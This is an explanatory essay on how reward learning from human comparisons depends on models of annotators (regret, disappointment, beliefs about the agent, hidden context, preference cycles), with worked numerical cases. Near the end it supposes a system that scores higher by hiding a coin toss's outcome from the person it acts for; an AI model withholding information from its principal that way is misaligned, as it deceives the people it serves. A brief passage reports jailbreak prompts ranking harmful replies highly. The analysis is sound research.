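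Regret training may have failed in the new game for two reasons. The control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that the training was tiring. On a seven-point scale, subjects trained in regret rated their difficulty focusing at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return, and their skill at the calculation at 4.6, compared with 6.0. Yet they agreed more with the rule they had been taught, at 6.6 compared with 4.8. People may therefore endorse regret as a standard without being able to calculate it. This fits the objection by Assmus and colleagues that annotators may not know the optimal policy. An annotator in the control group could reach most of the answers that regret gives by noticing whether the van was getting closer to its destination.

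These figures come from people who understood the game well. The researchers discarded 19 of 49 subjects in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment for poor comprehension or inattention. Those discarded from the training experiment included nine people from the control group, nine from the partial-return group and only one from the regret group, so assignment to the remaining groups was no longer purely random. Developers who don't know the reward could not test their annotators on it in this way.

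Steering usually improved the learned reward as well. The main exception was partial-return training. Subjects followed the rule, but the program often failed to learn good driving because too few of the randomly generated segments ended early for the partial-return model to work well. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such segments improved the results.

If showing annotators a number on the screen can raise their agreement with a model by 20 percentage points, the model's good fit to their choices partly reflects the instructions. Annotators may also have their own aims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Lauren Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

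### Decisions or results

Another experiment could separate the two kinds of regret because it added chance to the delivery game, in the form of tunnels. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, at no cost. This is a good gamble far from the destination, because the van may save many steps, and a bad one close to it. Entering a tunnel can therefore be the right decision and still leave the van worse off.

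Ten subjects answered the neutral question about which path they preferred. Ten others answered the question about better decision-making, which should favour advantage-based regret. A third group of ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to favour outcome-based regret. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reverse its sign and call it the change in expected return.) The percentages of answers that agreed with each model were:

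| | Outcome-based regret | Advantage-based regret |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| Question designed to favour the model | 69.4 | 61.2 |

Under the neutral question, the two models differ by 1.9 percentage points, or at most ten answers out of 500. Their predictions can differ only for segments that enter a tunnel, and vans that move at random may not enter one often. The experiment therefore gives almost no indication of whether people naturally judge decisions or results.

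The questions did not work as intended either. Asking about decision-making lowered agreement with advantage-based regret, although not significantly, and the cross-entropy loss moved slightly in the other direction. The question designed for outcome-based regret made the answers fit advantage-based regret significantly better. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that the interface could switch people between judging decisions and judging results, but this experiment does not confirm it. Loewenfeld's study, in which many principals paid bonuses for lucky bets, remains clearer evidence of how people treat luck when they judge someone else's choice.

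### What the annotator thinks the agent can do

All of these models assume that annotators have optimal behaviour in mind. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose instead that annotators have in mind the agent they expect to result from the training. Let b be the policy that an annotator believes this agent will follow. The belief-based model replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under b:

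A^b(s,a) = Q^b(s,a) − V^b(s)

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(α × [sum of A^b over σ₁ − sum of A^b over σ₂])

α sets how consistently the annotator picks the better segment, and the formula leaves out discounting. If b is optimal, the formula reduces to the advantage-based regret model.

The main example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or by a longer road inland. Suppose the short road carries a penalty of 1, the long road a penalty of 3, and a fall a further penalty of 20. The annotator compares two clips, one for each road, that end just after the car has turned onto the road, and α is 1. An annotator who assumes perfect driving considers the short road better by 2 and picks it with probability 0.88. An annotator who thinks the car has a 20% chance of going over the edge expects a penalty of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 on the short road. The long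 road is then better by 2, and the probability of picking the short road drops to 0.12. The two roads are equally good if the chance of a fall is 10%.

If an annotator assumes perfect driving and prefers the cliff road, a car that learns imperfectly may drive off the cliff. If an annotator expects too little of the car, a capable car will learn to take a needless detour. Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should assume optimal behaviour only if they can give unlimited, error-free answers and the agent can behave optimally. Otherwise, they should judge by the best policy the agent can reach through training.

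The formula gives a less cautious answer when a clip shows the whole drive. If each action has only one possible result, the advantages telescope, as they did for outcome-based regret, leaving only the partial return and the believed values of the first and last states. A car that has already passed the cliff is safe, so the annotator's doubts about its steering no longer count against the cliff road. The model therefore accounts for what might go wrong after a clip, but it accounts for what might have gone wrong during the clip only if the car's mistakes are treated as chance events, like skidding on ice.

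How much a wrong belief can cost depends on the size of the error. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the annotator misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the expected total reward of the trained agent falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The error does no harm unless it changes which action ranks first. If it does, the agent loses at most δ each time it visits that state, and its discounted visits add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). With an error of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The proof assumes that segments are one step long, that annotators make no errors given their beliefs, and that the agent can learn a separate action for every state.

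When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues put the largest one into the same formula. The resulting limit on the loss seems too low if two errors occur in the same state. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 7 and nothing happens afterwards, so γ can be set to 0. An annotator who undervalues the first by 2 and overvalues the second by 2 sees them as worth 8 and 9 and prefers the second. The loss is 3, but the formula gives a maximum of 2.

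They also simulated mistaken beliefs in a small grid world with cliffs. The agent made a certain share of its moves at random, a simulated annotator assumed some share, possibly the wrong one, and the agent learned by contrastive preference learning. The average total rewards were:

| Share of random moves the annotator assumes | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
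|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. For the clumsier agents, it improved on the assumption of perfect play by only 0.37 and 1.09. Underestimating a perfect agent worsened the result by at least 4.4.

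### A video of a crash

Dandekar and colleagues used videos from a driving simulator to test whether real annotators think about an agent's abilities. One group first watched a car obey the rules and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, both cars drove legally along the same path, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously.

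All three groups compared the same videos, so neither partial return nor advantage-based regret predicts a difference between them. But people who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. For two people picked at random, one from each of these groups, the probability that the one who saw the crash gave more cautious answers was 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video.

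The researchers recruited 259 people, kept the 146 who passed attention checks, and analysed 46 per group. They used only answers given with extremely high confidence, which may have excluded people who found the choice difficult. The instructions said the answers would help improve a self-driving car, which encouraged participants to think about what the car might learn. Annotators who are only asked to pick the better clip may think about this less.

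A crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing their opinion of this car. To check, the researchers asked participants after the video which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe the car sounded in their replies. The ratings were lower after the crash, so the video affected what people thought of the car. This doesn't show that the change in opinion caused the change in preferences, and the researchers did not test whether the belief-based formula predicts individual answers better than the regret model does.

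Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators a sample of the current agent's behaviour before asking for preferences, and updating the sample as training proceeds. They add that the sample must be representative, because a developer could use flattering clips to steer the answers.

### Training methods that use regret

Two recent training methods use the newer formula for regret, which takes account of the policy that produced the behaviour.

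*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong without this information. A poor policy does better by going to one state, while the best policy does better by going to another. If a program assumes that all the segments come from the best policy, the preferences look contradictory, and only chance in the environment can account for them. Cho and colleagues therefore label each segment with the policy that produced it. Their score for an action is the logarithm of its probability under the policy being learned, as in contrastive preference learning, minus a penalty for how far the policy that produced the segment is expected to depart from the learned policy in later steps. They report significant improvements on simulated robot-arm tasks, using fixed collections of segments from one policy or from several.

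*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts the idea to text and calls it regret-based preference optimization, or RePO. Its score is DPO's score minus a similar penalty for later steps. When nobody knows which model wrote a text, a simpler version treats the text as the only one its author could have written. The researchers trained two sizes of the open language model Qwen3 and compared the results with several other methods, including Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which builds on prospect theory. Higher scores are better in every column:

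| Method | AlpacaEval 2, small model | Arena-Hard, small model | Arena-Hard, larger model | GSM8K, larger model | MATH, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 23.4 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 30.4 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 36.6 | 27.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |
| RePO, author unknown | 35.0 | 26.6 | 59.9 | 91.1 | 65.7 |

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. GSM8K and MATH are sets of math problems. RePO clearly beats DPO, but KTO has the best score in three of the five columns. The size of RePO's lead over DPO is uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives DPO 63.7 on MATH with the larger model, which would reduce the lead there from about nine points to two.

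These results are not evidence of how people form preferences, because the experiments did not use human annotators. For the general tasks, the training pairs came from a synthetic dataset of answers by four Qwen models, and language models also judged the results. For mathematics, the preferred solution was the one with the correct answer. The paper nevertheless presents the results as support for interpreting human feedback through regret.

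Even with human labels, a higher score would be weak evidence about psychology. A method can score higher because it uses extra information, such as which policy produced the text, or because its formula is easier to optimise. If scores did show how annotators think, KTO's results would support prospect theory at least as strongly as RePO's support regret. A direct test would compare how well each formula predicts human answers that were not used to fit it, as Knox and colleagues did with the van. Cho and colleagues are more careful on this point and write that it is unclear how humans evaluate their preferences.

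The masking experiment in the RePO paper has the same limitation, because a rule assigned its labels too. The researchers took correct solutions, cut off the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text), and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Training on these extra pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score with the larger model from 85.2 to 88.6, while RePO's rose only from 90.6 to 91.0. The researchers infer that RePO already has a built-in preference for finished reasoning. They regard this preference as characteristic of human judgement, and it may well be, but the experiment doesn't test that.

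### Answers without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preference to report, although every preference model so far assumes that they do. Their evidence comes from two existing datasets in which the same person rated identical or similar material more than once.

The first dataset, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbots' replies. One annotator rated the same friendly answer to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%). Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were exactly the same. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about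 whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and later as 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. All 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so these proportions don't apply to annotation in general.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

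Averaging over more people may not remove the problem, because the inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but it isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Inattention could also account for some of the erratic ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording.

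These are ratings of single items, so they don't directly measure how often a comparison between two segments would change. Someone who rates more generously on one day than on another might still rank any two replies in the same order. The subjects in the delivery game also had more information, since they had learned the rewards and passed a test on them.

The regret model can explain some of this instability. Almost any polite reply to "Hello" is about as good as the best one, so two such replies both have a regret near zero, and the model correctly predicts that annotators will choose each about half the time. It cannot explain the ratings of the reactor requests this way, because complying with either request would be a serious mistake. If wording alone can change how serious the mistake looks to an annotator, a reward fitted to such ratings will partly reflect the wording.

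## How a mismatch changes the learned reward

A program that learns a reward has to assume how annotators judge, and the experiments are consistent with several ways of judging. Four worked cases show what happens when the program's assumption is wrong.

The cases use invented numbers. In all of them, each segment shows one decision, and then the episode ends. The program uses the advantage-based model, so it gives each action one score, whatever the result. It has unlimited answers from annotators, whose errors follow the logistic rule. In the first three cases, money counts as utility and annotators compare a gamble with a safe action that always pays 0. The program then learns only the gap between the two actions' scores. It calculates this gap, the gamble's score minus the safe action's, by applying the inverse logistic function to the share of annotators who pick the gamble.

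### Case 1: annotators judge the result

The gamble pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, and the safe action is better. Annotators who judged the decision would pick the gamble with probability logistic(−1.1) = 0.25, whether the clip showed a win or a loss.

These annotators judge the result instead. They pick a winning clip over the safe one with probability logistic(1) = 0.73, and they almost never pick a losing clip. Over all the clips, the gamble's share is

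0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.000 = 0.658

and the inverse logistic of 0.658 is +0.65. The program has learned that gambling is better by 0.65, when it is really worse by 1.1. A robot trained on these scores will gamble every time.

The error arises because an annotator can do no more than reject a losing clip. Making the loss larger hardly changes the answers:

| Loss | Average value of the gamble | Share who pick it | Learned gap |
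|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 68.5% | +0.78 |
| 5 | +0.4 | 65.9% | +0.66 |
| 20 | −1.1 | 65.8% | +0.65 |
| 100 | −9.1 | 65.8% | +0.65 |

Switching to the outcome-based formula would remove the mismatch, but the size of the loss would still be hard to learn, because annotators would pick a clip with a loss of 20 only about once in 485 million comparisons.

More careful annotators would make things worse. If everyone always picked the better result, the gamble would win 90% of the comparisons and the learned gap would rise to 2.2. Taking a majority vote among many annotators has the same effect, since the majority would pick the better result every time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent projects reduce their data to majority votes before fitting a reward.

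Training can also magnify a small gap between scores. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With this penalty, the best policy weights each action's starting probability by exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If a robot starts out gambling half the time, a gap of 0.65 in favor of gambling raises this to about 66% when β is 1 and about 99.9% when β is 10.

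### Luck as hidden context

Case 1 is an example of *hidden context*, a term that *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects annotators' answers but is not an input to the learned score. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A few users need the grant badly. The comparisons record how many users prefer each answer but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. In case 1, the hidden context is luck, because annotators see the result but the score depends only on the action.

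Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context the usual fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another option. This average gives little weight to extreme values, because losing a comparison by 20 counts the same as losing by 5.

Whether this does harm depends on how luck differs between the options. If every option has the same kind of luck, independent of the others', the fit still ranks them correctly under mild conditions. Case 1 doesn't qualify because the gamble involves luck and the safe action doesn't.

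The learned reward can also be too cautious. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, options lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 is worth its position on the scale, while each one above 0.8 is worth either double its position or nothing, with equal probability. An option at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but its Borda count is the same as that of an option worth 0.4, because it loses to every option below 0.8 half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average value.

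The same researchers found a similar effect in real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators picked the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one, but the learned score did not depend on which question they had answered. On *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, the score fitted to the helpfulness answers ranked the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for the score fitted to the harmlessness answers and 25.1% for the score fitted to both.

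Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited answers. Halpern and colleagues note that this is true even for two options, unless the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with its advantage. The logistic function is not linear, so the average probability does not determine the average value.

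### Case 2: annotators weigh one large regret heavily

Now suppose that annotators judge the decision before they know the result, as the advantage-based model requires, but follow regret theory with φ(d) = d^1.5. The gamble pays 3 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. It is worth 2.7 − 2 = +0.7 on average, so the robot should take it. Regret theory's sum for the gamble is

0.9 × 3^1.5 − 0.1 × 20^1.5 = 4.68 − 8.94 = −4.27

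Annotators pick the gamble with probability 0.014, while the advantage-based model predicts 0.67. The program learns a gap of −4.27, so the robot refuses a gamble that would have gained it 0.7 on average.

The gamble breaks even at a win of 2.22, but these annotators favour it only when the win exceeds 4.62. The robot will be too cautious about every gamble with a win between these values. If the developers also treat the score as a reward, as many do with learned advantages, the robot will even accept a detour with a penalty of 4 to avoid the gamble.

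### Case 3: annotators dislike disappointment

The gamble is the same as in case 2, but annotators value each option by Bell's model of disappointment. In his formula, elation has a weight e and disappointment a weight d, and the gamble is worth

0.7 + (e − d) × 0.9 × 0.1 × 23 = 0.7 − 2.07 × (d − e)

where 23 is the distance between the two payoffs. The value falls below zero, and most annotators reject the gamble, once d exceeds e by more than 0.7/2.07 = 0.34. With a difference of 0.5, which also produced Allais's pattern, the program learns a gap of −0.34 instead of +0.7.

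The other models of disappointment also predict that people will reject the gamble, though by different margins. In Gul's model, people reject it when β is above 0.35. In Loomes and Sugden's model, with D(g) = 0.2g² for positive gaps, the gamble is worth −6.9, because squaring the gap gives heavy weight to a loss that falls 20.7 short of the average. Most of the students whose answers Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt analysed were averse to disappointment when success was likely, as it is here.

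The program's own results would not reveal the mistake in any of these three cases, because with only one comparison and one gap to fit, the fit is always perfect. An annotator who values the gamble at +0.7 and fears regret gives the same answers as one who values it at −4.27 and has no such fear. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a general form of this difficulty in a review of earlier work. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a program which tries to learn both what people want and how they choose from the same behaviour, and which favours the simplest joint explanation, will always find some explanations that fit but are badly wrong.

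### Case 4: one score for each option in a cycle

The last case uses the long shot, the likely win and the sure thing, which pay 18, 8 and 4, with the same utilities and regret function that made preferences among them run in a circle. Annotators compare all three pairs equally often, and the program gives each option one score. The best fit puts the long shot at 0.24, the likely win at 0 and the sure thing at −0.62:

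| Comparison | Regret theory's sum | Share of annotators | Share under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win over long shot | 0.46 | 61% | 44% |
| Long shot over sure thing | 1.94 | 87% | 70% |
| Sure thing over likely win | 0.09 | 52% | 35% |

The fitted order puts the long shot first, the likely win second and the sure thing last, which reverses two of the annotators' three majority preferences. The long shot comes first because it beats the sure thing by so much, even though it has the lowest expected utility of the three, at 3.029 compared with 3.031 for the sure thing and 3.17 for the likely win.

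Unlimited data would not help here either. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own choice probability, but have only n − 1 independent score differences. With three options, the program has two numbers to fit three probabilities, and with ten options it has nine numbers to fit 45.

The method in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits such preferences into a consistent ranking and a cycle. For the three sums in the table, the method gives a cyclic part of 0.83 in each comparison. The consistent part puts the long shot 0.37 ahead of the likely win, and the likely win 0.74 ahead of the sure thing. Giving each option a single score discards the whole cycle, even though it is larger than either of these gaps.

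Some methods keep the cycle. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy directly on the choice probabilities and looks for the one that does best against its strongest rival. When preferences form a cycle, it gives a *maximal lottery*, which picks among the options at random. Here it would pick the likely win 73% of the time, the sure thing 22% and the long shot, which has the highest fitted score, only 4%.

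Halpern and colleagues point out that majorities can form a cycle even if every annotator has a consistent ranking, provided the rankings differ. A cycle in pooled answers therefore doesn't prove that anyone feels regret.

### Which pairs annotators see

If people really chose by the logistic rule, with one fixed score for each option, the selection of pairs would affect only how quickly the program learns. With a cycle, it can decide the result. Leaving out any one of the three pairs in case 4 lets the scores fit the remaining answers exactly, but the order depends on the missing pair:

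| Pairs compared | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | Long shot | Likely win | Sure thing |
| All but long shot and sure thing | Sure thing | Likely win | Long shot |
| All but likely win and long shot | Long shot | Sure thing | Likely win |
| All but sure thing and likely win | Likely win | Long shot | Sure thing |

A developer could make any of the three options come first without changing any answers. A less drastic imbalance in how often annotators see each pair can also change the order. The likely win overtakes the long shot if annotators see those two together more than about 1.75 times as often as each of the other pairs.

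Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general rule behind this. When no set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities, the program learns the scores whose predictions are closest to them on average, weighting each pair by how often annotators compare it. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, show the effect with three rock-paper-scissors players, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. If all the pairs meet equally often, the fit correctly rates the players as equal but wrongly gives each an even chance in every game. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, rock gets the highest rating.

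Near-copies of an option have a similar effect, because they change how often the others are compared with that kind of option. Adding two almost identical long shots to the three options, and comparing all pairs equally often, puts the likely win first because it now has three long shots to beat instead of one. Halpern and colleagues regard near-copies as a natural problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them, though developers must still decide when two answers count as close. A robot that mostly gambles early in its training would similarly fill the data with clips of gambling.

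Pukdee and colleagues also identify a kind of data that always fits the logistic rule. If one source supplies all the winners and another independently supplies all the losers, some set of scores will reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. Developers who generate "good" and "bad" answers separately may therefore see a perfect fit, but it would not be evidence of how people judge.

### Shared and separate random seeds

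Simulators produce chance events from a starting number called a *random seed*. If two clips share a seed and use it in the same way, both robots face the same luck; otherwise, their luck is independent. Sharing a seed makes no difference in the first three cases, because the safe action involves no luck, but it matters when both actions are risky.

In case 4, all three options depended on the same tickets. Suppose instead that the long shot and the likely win have separate draws and the annotators know this. The long shot can then win when the likely win pays nothing, which was impossible before. Regret theory's sum for the likely win over the long shot changes from +0.46 to −0.66. The other two sums stay the same because the sure thing pays 4 on any draw.

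Annotators now prefer the long shot to both other options and the sure thing to the likely win, so their preferences no longer form a cycle. The learned scores become 1.07 for the long shot, 0 for the likely win and −0.25 for the sure thing. The long shot's lead has more than quadrupled, although no payoff or probability has changed. The fit still ranks the likely win above the sure thing, against the annotators' preference, because they choose the likely win over the long shot more often than they choose the sure thing over the long shot.

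Seeds also matter when annotators judge results, as in case 1. Suppose they compare the gamble from that case with a version that pays 0.5 less whether it wins or loses. With shared seeds, the original gamble always pays 0.5 more, and the program learns this gap. With separate seeds, one gamble wins and the other loses in 18% of the pairs, so luck decides the answer in those pairs. The learned gap shrinks to 0.41 but keeps the right sign, as expected from the result about independent luck of the same kind.

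Shared seeds can also distort the learned reward. Bets R and S from the matching experiment are equally good, but when they share a seed, S gives the better result in two of the three states. Annotators who judge results would pick S about two thirds of the time, and the program would score it 0.69 above R. With separate seeds, each bet would win half the comparisons, and the program would score them equally.

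Sharing seeds helps when luck affects both actions alike, but does harm when the two actions do well in different states. Anyone who reuses a set of comparisons needs to know whether its creators shared seeds.

### General results on wrong models of people

The four cases use numbers chosen to produce errors, so they don't show how common such errors are. Researchers have asked more generally how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. Much of this work concerns *demonstrations* rather than comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the program infers the reward from their actions.

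*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the one the program infers. The construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

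The encouraging result rules out such constructions by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward's parameters. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

where c is the smallest curvature and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model of the person improves, this limit on the error falls in proportion.

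The cases above are compatible with this result because their models are far from accurate. In case 1, the advantage-based model predicts that 25% of annotators will pick the gamble, but 66% do. In case 2, it predicts 67%, but only 1.4% do. The curvature also explains why large losses are hard to learn. Under the logistic rule, the curvature for a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice, so it is close to zero when annotators nearly always agree. The limit on the error is then too loose to be useful.

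Hong and colleagues also measured these errors in small grid worlds, where a simulated person could head for a distant goal past patches of lava or stop at a nearer point with a smaller reward. 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the risk of such slips and others were short-sighted, but the program that inferred their rewards assumed neither fault. The error in the inferred reward grew with the difference between the person and the program's model of them, but less than proportionally.

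In a test with real behaviour, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then moved the program's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards this policy. As the model improved, the program inferred the landing pad's position more accurately, with no sudden failures.

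*Human irrationality* (2021) found that when a program was given a simulated person's bias, the bias sometimes hindered and sometimes helped it to infer the reward. Assuming ordinary noisy rationality instead caused much larger errors than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they cannot see the one at the top. A program built on the assumption that they can see both will infer that the top reward isn't much better. By the same logic, ignoring annotators' fear of regret does more harm than the fear itself.

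Skalse and Abate go further and derive necessary and sufficient conditions, which specify exactly how a person may depart from each standard model without making the inferred reward wrong. They also describe work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on programs that are mistaken about which options a person was choosing from, which can be catastrophic. Regret depends on the options an annotator has in mind, so a program that learns from regret-based preferences could make a similar mistake.

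Other errors come from the program's model of the world or from the form of the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies tasks in which the program must estimate a state it cannot observe. With suitable settings, the resulting bias falls with the square root of the error in the estimates, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter. Halpern and colleagues describe how a fitted reward that is a weighted sum of features, like the one in the delivery game, can rank two options in the wrong order even if every annotator prefers the same one. This can happen because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

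### When the errors vanish

In a task without chance, three of the four errors disappear. Judging the decision is the same as judging the result, nothing can turn out worse than expected, and preferences cannot form a cycle because annotators always prefer the better result. As in the delivery game, a curved φ cannot reverse a direct comparison, but it still distorts the gaps between results, and if the pairs are selected unevenly, that distortion can make the learned order wrong.

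For example, suppose that four actions are worth 5, 4, 2.5 and 0 for certain. Annotators with φ(d) = d^1.5 compare the 5 with the 2.5, the 2.5 with the 0, and the 4 with the 0, but no other pairs. The program scores the 5 at 2 × 2.5^1.5 ≈ 7.9 above the 0, and the 4 at 4^1.5 = 8 above it. So it ranks the 4 above the 5, although the annotators would choose the 5 if they saw the two together.

Small stakes remove the error in case 1. "Small" here means small compared with the noise in annotators' answers. Near zero the logistic curve is almost straight, so averaging the probabilities gives nearly the same result as averaging the payoffs. The table shrinks both payoffs in the same proportion:

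| Win and loss | Average value of the gamble | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −20 | −1.1 | +0.65 |
| 0.5 and −10 | −0.55 | +0.24 |
| 0.2 and −4 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 and −2 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| 0.01 and −0.2 | −0.011 | −0.011 |

Small stakes do not always help in the other cases. With φ(d) = d^1.5, dividing every payoff by 100 divides both halves of the sum in case 2 by 1,000, so the sum stays negative and annotators still reject the gamble, though by a tiny margin. Bell's threshold of 0.34 is also the same at any stakes. The robot still makes the wrong choice, but each mistake loses less. Small stakes do help when the regret function is nearly straight for small differences. With φ(d) = d + 0.2d² for positive differences, as in the first example of regret theory, annotators reject the gamble at full stakes but accept it once the stakes fall below about a ninth of that level.

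What matters most in case 2 is how curved φ is. With φ(d) = d^k, the regret sum for the gamble changes with k as follows:

| k | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.70 |
| 1.1 | +0.31 |
| 1.2 | −0.28 |
| 1.5 | −4.27 |

The sign changes at about k = 1.16, so even a mild curve makes the robot refuse this gamble. If the win were larger, the sign would change at a higher k. Bleichrodt and colleagues measured a median exponent of about 1.5, well above 1.16, but later tests cast doubt on whether people apply such a curve at all.

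## Separating what annotators value from what they would regret

In case 2, annotators turned down a gamble worth 0.7 on average because they would badly regret losing 20. The robot learned to turn it down too, which is a mistake only if regret should not influence the robot's choices.

### Whether regret should count

Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that people may reasonably take regret into account. They reasoned that a feeling is an experience, so it can't be rational or irrational the way a choice can. Someone who loses 20 and regrets it has suffered both the loss and the regret, so it makes sense to allow for both when deciding whether to gamble.

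Others object that regret theory permits preference cycles. Bleichrodt and colleagues noted in 2007 that some authors refuse to use it as a guide to good decisions for this reason. The usual worry is the money pump, in which a trader charges a person with cyclic preferences a fee for each swap around the cycle.

As Loomes and Sugden replied, someone who compares all the options together picks one and stops trading. But a system that acts on the person's behalf will pay every fee if it has learned only from pairs and evaluates each swap separately.

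Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker consider regret itself a self-inflicted harm when the odds are known. Losing a good bet with known odds doesn't reveal a mistake or teach anything about the next bet. Regret then only adds to the loss, and avoiding the bet for fear of regret gives up its average gain. When the odds are unknown, regret may be more useful, because a bad result is some evidence that the choice was poor.

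If regret over known odds is self-inflicted harm, a system that acts for someone else should work out what the person values, ignore the regret and take the gamble. Over 1,000 such gambles, the person would gain 700 on average.

If regret counts, the system should consider how much regret the person will feel. This may be less than the annotators' choices suggest, because people feel less regret about outcomes they were not responsible for. Regret also depends on what the person finds out. Someone who sees only the total after 1,000 independent gambles has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up worse off than if the system had refused them all.

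Counting regret can also reward the system for hiding information. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing, the toss scores higher, at 3.4 against 0.4, if the person sees the coin land whichever option is chosen. But a system that could hide the coin would score higher still by taking the sure 4, which keeps its full value as long as the person never learns what they missed. If regret doesn't count, the system tosses the coin for an average of 5, and hiding the coin doesn't raise its score.

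### What choices alone cannot settle

Whichever view developers take, they need to know how much regret has affected the annotators' answers. Suppose that annotators pick the gamble in case 2 only 1.4% of the time, and that the program doesn't know how they value its two outcomes. At least three explanations fit:

| How annotators choose | Value of the frequent outcome | Value of the rare outcome |
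|---|---|---|
| They favour the better average | 3 | −69.7 |
| They follow regret theory with φ(d) = d^1.5 | 3 | −20 |
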